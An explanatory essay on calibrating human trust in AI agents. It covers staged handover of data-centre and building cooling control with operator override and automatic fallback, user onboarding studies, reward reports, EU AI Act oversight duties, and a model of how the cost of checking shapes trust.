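An organisation can reduce the harm from misplaced trust by limiting what the agent may do until it has a record to be judged by, and by making its work easier to check. Neither measure requires explaining the agent's policy or letting the agent manage its users' trust. The best-documented example of giving an agent control in stages is the cooling of large buildings.

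### From advice to control

In 2016 Google and its AI company DeepMind built a system that recommended cooling settings for Google's data centres. Operators vetted each recommendation and carried it out themselves. Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, report that the operators learned some new practices from the system, such as spreading the cooling load over more machines. But the operators also found that following the advice took too much effort, and asked whether the system could make the same savings without them.

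By August 2018 the system controlled the cooling directly in several data centres. Every five minutes it takes readings from thousands of sensors, and neural networks predict how different actions would affect energy use. The system discards actions it has low confidence in and actions that would break the operators' safety limits. The data centre's own controller then checks the chosen action against a second set of limits. If the system breaks a limit, control passes smoothly to the conventional rules. Operators can also switch to those rules at any time.

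These safeguards reduce the harm from errors in trust, though they don't make anyone's trust more accurate. In the wine glass example, if a padded floor cut the loss from 9 points to 1, the robot would need a success rate of 25 per cent instead of 75, and a user who overestimated it would lose much less.

Google also started with narrow operating limits, giving up some savings for safety, and planned to widen them later. Over nine months, the improvement in cooling efficiency grew from 12 to about 30 per cent. Google itself measured this against past performance, so other changes at the data centres may have contributed. At this stage operators also learned methods they might not have tried themselves. One was surprised to see the system use winter weather to make the water colder than normal, which saved energy.

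This system may not have used reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) doesn't count it as a confirmed case, because it may have used predictive control, which forecasts the results of possible actions and picks the best. The survey does count a later system for commercial buildings, and that system's developers describe its core algorithm as similar to Google's.

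### What building managers had to learn

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) reports three-month tests of that later agent, BCOOLER, at two sites: a university, and a mixed site with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. BCOOLER received more reward when the cooling plant used less energy, though hand-written rules still decided how many chillers to run. It alternated daily with the plant's existing rule-based controller, so both faced similar weather. BCOOLER used 9 per cent less energy than the existing controller at one site and 13 per cent less at the other, and kept within the comfort limits about as often.

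Alternating days between the agent and what they would otherwise have used let the managers keep comparing the two. The agent's savings were larger in cool weather and at low load than on hot, busy days, so the managers had reason to trust it more in some conditions than in others.

BCOOLER took control only after an operator at Trane, which ran the building's control system, switched it on. Control returned to the old rules automatically if BCOOLER broke a limit by more than the tolerated amount or failed to produce an action. Trane and the developers could also switch it off if its choices made them uneasy. Only Trane could switch it back on, so each time a person had to decide whether to rely on the agent again.

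The managers found it hardest to learn how to state what they wanted. They could easily recognise unacceptable situations, but nobody had ever asked them to list every one in advance. The final list had 59 limits on the agent's actions and 24 on the results, such as water temperatures. Some limits conflicted, leaving the agent with no permitted action. Others were so tight that the old controller also broke them. A manager who judged BCOOLER only by its violations would therefore have trusted it too little.

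BCOOLER's developers found that a standard measure of accuracy could be misleading. An early version of its neural network predicted energy use well without accounting for the effects of the agent's actions, because the old controller had rarely varied its settings and the weather and the load were enough to make good predictions. The developers therefore wrote tests based on engineering knowledge, such as checking that two chillers were predicted to use more power than one at a low load, but less at a high load. A combined score on these tests became the main factor in deciding whether to deploy a new version. Buyers of other agents could ask for similar tests.

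Operators also need to know when an agent is experimenting. BCOOLER retrained every day and used 5 per cent of its decisions, or about 14 a day, to try promising actions with uncertain outcomes. An operator who didn't know this could mistake an experiment for a fault. Some sound choices also looked wrong, such as setting a chiller to 47°F when the maximum permitted water temperature was 45°F. The chiller's sensor read 2°F higher than the main sensor, so BCOOLER chose 47°F to get water at 45°F.

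Neither account measured the operators' trust or compared a staged handover with an immediate one. They show that the approach is workable, but not that it produces calibrated trust. The trials were also too short to reliably reveal rare faults. Each building had roughly 45 days of AI control, and a fault that occurs once a year on average has only about a 12 per cent chance of appearing in that time.

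### Telling new users about the limits

Members of the public who use an agent at home or on a phone rarely get months of supervised trials and may get only a short introduction. The best recent test suggests that a short introduction does little to calibrate trust. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) asked 418 people in Britain to judge an AI that looks for skin cancer in photographs. The AI was an image classifier, not a reinforcement learning agent.

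The researchers divided participants among five introductions:

- no example predictions
- two examples in which the AI was confident
- two examples in which it was unsure
- one example of each kind
- one example of each kind, plus a demonstration that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photo could greatly change the AI's prediction

Everyone then saw 15 cases, each with a cancer score, a reliability score and a saliency map. For each case they rated their trust in the prediction and estimated its accuracy, and the participants with the best estimates earned a bonus.

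Whether the examples showed the AI confident or unsure made no detectable difference. The demonstration of the AI's limits had the clearest effect, compared with the introduction without examples. Ventura and colleagues compared people's ratings with six measures of the AI's performance. The demonstration significantly affected how well calibrated trust was on three of these measures, and how well calibrated estimated accuracy was on four. It had no significant effect on a general trust questionnaire once the researchers adjusted for differences between participants, such as how readily they trust AI. On average, the introductions explained only about 3 per cent of the variation in how well calibrated the case ratings were.

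Which of five sets of cases a person saw explained about 31 per cent of the variation in trust calibration. This could be simply because the sets differed in accuracy, whereas Ventura and colleagues conclude that people noticed how good the predictions were. If everyone rated every prediction at 70 per cent, people whose set was 70 per cent accurate would count as perfectly calibrated and people whose set was 50 per cent accurate would be off by 20 points, even though nobody had noticed anything. The sets explained only about 6 per cent of the variation in the trust ratings themselves, which suggests that much of the effect arose this way.

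The researchers also found no evidence that calibration improved over the 15 cases. Participants never saw the correct diagnoses, so they had little to learn from, and the analysis meant to track calibration over time didn't produce reliable results. People may therefore learn little from using an AI without feedback, but the experiment doesn't show that experience is useless.

In *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction*, Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues (2026) propose a more active introduction to robots, which they call capability onboarding. Users would experience what the robot can and can't do in structured first sessions before using it unsupervised. At present, drivers of partly automated cars often discover the car's limits by watching it fail during their first few drives.

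Nobody has tested this proposal, but it would let users see outcomes, which the skin-cancer study did not. The sessions would have to deliberately include difficult cases. Suppose one glass in twenty is wet, and a robot hands over wet glasses successfully 60 per cent of the time. A user who watched five ordinary handovers would have only about a 23 per cent chance of seeing any wet glass, but would have a 92 per cent chance of seeing at least one failure if all five glasses were wet. The trainer would then have to explain that wet glasses are rare, or users might trust the robot too little with dry ones.

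One session won't be enough for an agent that keeps changing. Pagliarani and colleagues warn that a learned policy may improve while the user still judges it by the first session. Trust may also grow through months of uneventful use, even as the robot's parts wear out. An organisation could repeat the session after each update, with demonstrations that contrast the old and new versions. It could also ask users to estimate the robot's success rate, then compare their estimates with the measured rate, counting overestimates and underestimates separately.

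### A record of what the agent optimises

Users can't keep their beliefs about an agent up to date if nobody records how it has changed. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) proposes a document that designers keep updating after release. It records what the system optimises, why the designers chose that objective, what feedback the system learns from, and how its behaviour has changed in use. The designers also write down what they expect and what evidence would prove them wrong.

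Organisations more commonly publish a model card, a short description of a trained model's intended uses and test results. Gilbert and colleagues argue that issuing a new card for each version isn't enough, because the cards leave out why the designers chose a learning method and how the system and its users affect each other over time. They give a full example of their alternative, the reward report, for Meta's chatbot BlenderBot 3, and shorter ones for systems that play games, recommend films and control traffic.

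*Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* (2023) describes six sections in a Reward Report. One covers performance measures and ways the system could fail, and another covers the outside groups the system deals with and how it stays accountable to them. For BCOOLER, such a report could state that the reward counts only energy, so comfort depends entirely on the limits. It could also list each limit the developers relaxed during the trial, with the date and the reason. An operator who noticed the agent behaving differently could then check whether its limits had changed.

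However, an earlier proposal, *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022), presents Reward Reports as a tool for designers and regulators, and they weren't written mainly for people like this operator. A passenger or a nurse is unlikely to read a long technical history, and neither proposal tests whether reading one improves anyone's judgement of an agent. End users would benefit more from a short notice, drawn from the report, of what changed in the last update and in which situations the agent now does better or worse.

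### The legal duty on automation bias

The European Union's AI Act directly addresses overtrust in high-risk systems, a legal category that covers certain sensitive uses of AI and some products that EU safety law already regulates. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, which shows the law as of 27 July 2026, providers must supply these systems in a way that lets human overseers "remain aware" of the tendency to rely on them automatically or too much. Overseers must also be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, override its output, and stop it safely.

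The duty requires providers to enable overseers to be aware of automation bias, but not to show that overseers have overcome it. That is weak protection, because awareness alone doesn't keep people checking the agent's decisions. An organisation could test its own overseers by planting errors in a simulator and counting how many they catch.

Article 14 doesn't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the duties for high-risk systems from August 2026, mainly because the technical standards were late. The duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act, including some biometric systems, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. For machinery, the Commission must instead add matching requirements to the machinery rules by 2 August 2028.

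The duty probably won't apply to some reinforcement learning agents. Under the new regulation, software intended only to optimise performance doesn't have a safety function, so an agent that only saves energy in an office building would probably not count as high-risk unless its failure could endanger people.

A milder training duty is already in force and isn't limited to high-risk systems. Providers and deployers must take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but they don't have to guarantee that any employee reaches a particular level.

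### What it costs to check

Users who know they should check an agent may still not do so if checking takes too long. *Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) studies this choice with a mathematical model in which users and AI developers adapt to each other over many rounds. It defines trust as checking less often. Developers choose between a safe product, which costs them more, and an unsafe one, which may bring a fine. Users can refuse the product, use it without checking, or check it and stop using it if it proves unsafe.

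With the values used in most of their examples, a safe product gives the user 4 points a round and an unsafe one costs the user 0.8. Over ten rounds, a user who never checks an unsafe product loses an average of 0.8 a round. A user who checks stops after the first round and loses an average of 0.08, plus the cost of checking. Checking therefore saves 0.72 points a round if the product is unsafe and nothing if it is safe. If q is the probability that the product is unsafe and ε is the cost of a check, checking every round beats never checking when:

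0.72q > ε

If a check costs 0.1, it is worthwhile when the chance of an unsafe product is above 14 per cent. If it costs 0.5, that chance must be above 69 per cent. If it costs more than 0.72, checking every round is worse than never checking, even if the product is certainly unsafe, though refusing the product would be better than either.

Users can save effort by checking less after a good start. In the model, some users check each of the first three rounds and, if all went well, check a quarter of the time after that. Over ten rounds with a safe product, they make 4.75 checks on average instead of 10.

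The cost of checking also affects what developers do. Bashir and colleagues ran simulations in which making a product safe cost 0.5 and the fine for an unsafe one was 0.1. When checking cost little, developers soon all made safe products. When checking cost 0.5, users stopped checking once products were safe, developers then made unsafe ones, and checking became common again. When checking cost 1, most users stopped checking, developers switched to unsafe products, and users eventually gave up on AI. Larger fines helped, and the best lasting outcome required fines above the cost of safety and a checking cost low enough for users to check at least occasionally.

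This model uses no data from real users, and its numbers are illustrative. It assumes that a check always reveals the truth and that a product is either safe or unsafe, whereas a trained agent may be reliable in one state and unreliable in the next. Its basic point about the effort of checking is still plausible, and an organisation can act on it. With a coding agent, showing the exact change beside its test results could shorten each review, and asking for approval only when an action is hard to undo would reduce the number of reviews.

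The organisation's goals can also affect whether people trust its agent. Balepur, Pei and Sundaram (2025), in *Do You Trust the Process?*, simulated a charity that used reinforcement learning to distribute goods such as solar panels. The more the charity valued saving resources, the better the agent met its goals and the more trust it lost among the people it served. A quota imposed from outside improved fairness and trust in some cases, but made the charity less successful. People have good reason to lose trust in such an agent, so better user training wouldn't be the right remedy.

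### Names, looks and demonstration videos

Users form expectations from a product's name and advertising before they receive any training. In 2024, NHTSA closed its investigation of Tesla crashes and found that the name "Autopilot" may lead drivers to think the system can do more than it can, and so to trust it too much.

The name is unlikely to be the only cause. In the 2022 survey of drivers, ProPILOT Assist users were far less comfortable treating their car as self-driving than Autopilot users were, which fits the idea that "Assist" lowers expectations. But Super Cruise users were the most comfortable, even though that name implies less automation than "Autopilot". The systems also differ in their design and customers, so the survey can't separate the effect of the name from these other differences.

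Pagliarani and colleagues see a similar problem with home robots, whose makers use friendly faces, soft fabrics and carefully selected videos to win trust before buyers have seen what the robot can do. They cite research in which people found cute robot faces more trustworthy, and people who had seen more fictional robots expected more of real ones. Modest claims reduce disappointment, but very low expectations can lead to lasting disuse.

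Companies can avoid both errors by publishing the robot's success rate on each advertised task. A robot that succeeds 60 per cent of the time needs only about 17 attempts to produce ten clips of successful attempts, so a demonstration video should also state how many attempts the company filmed.
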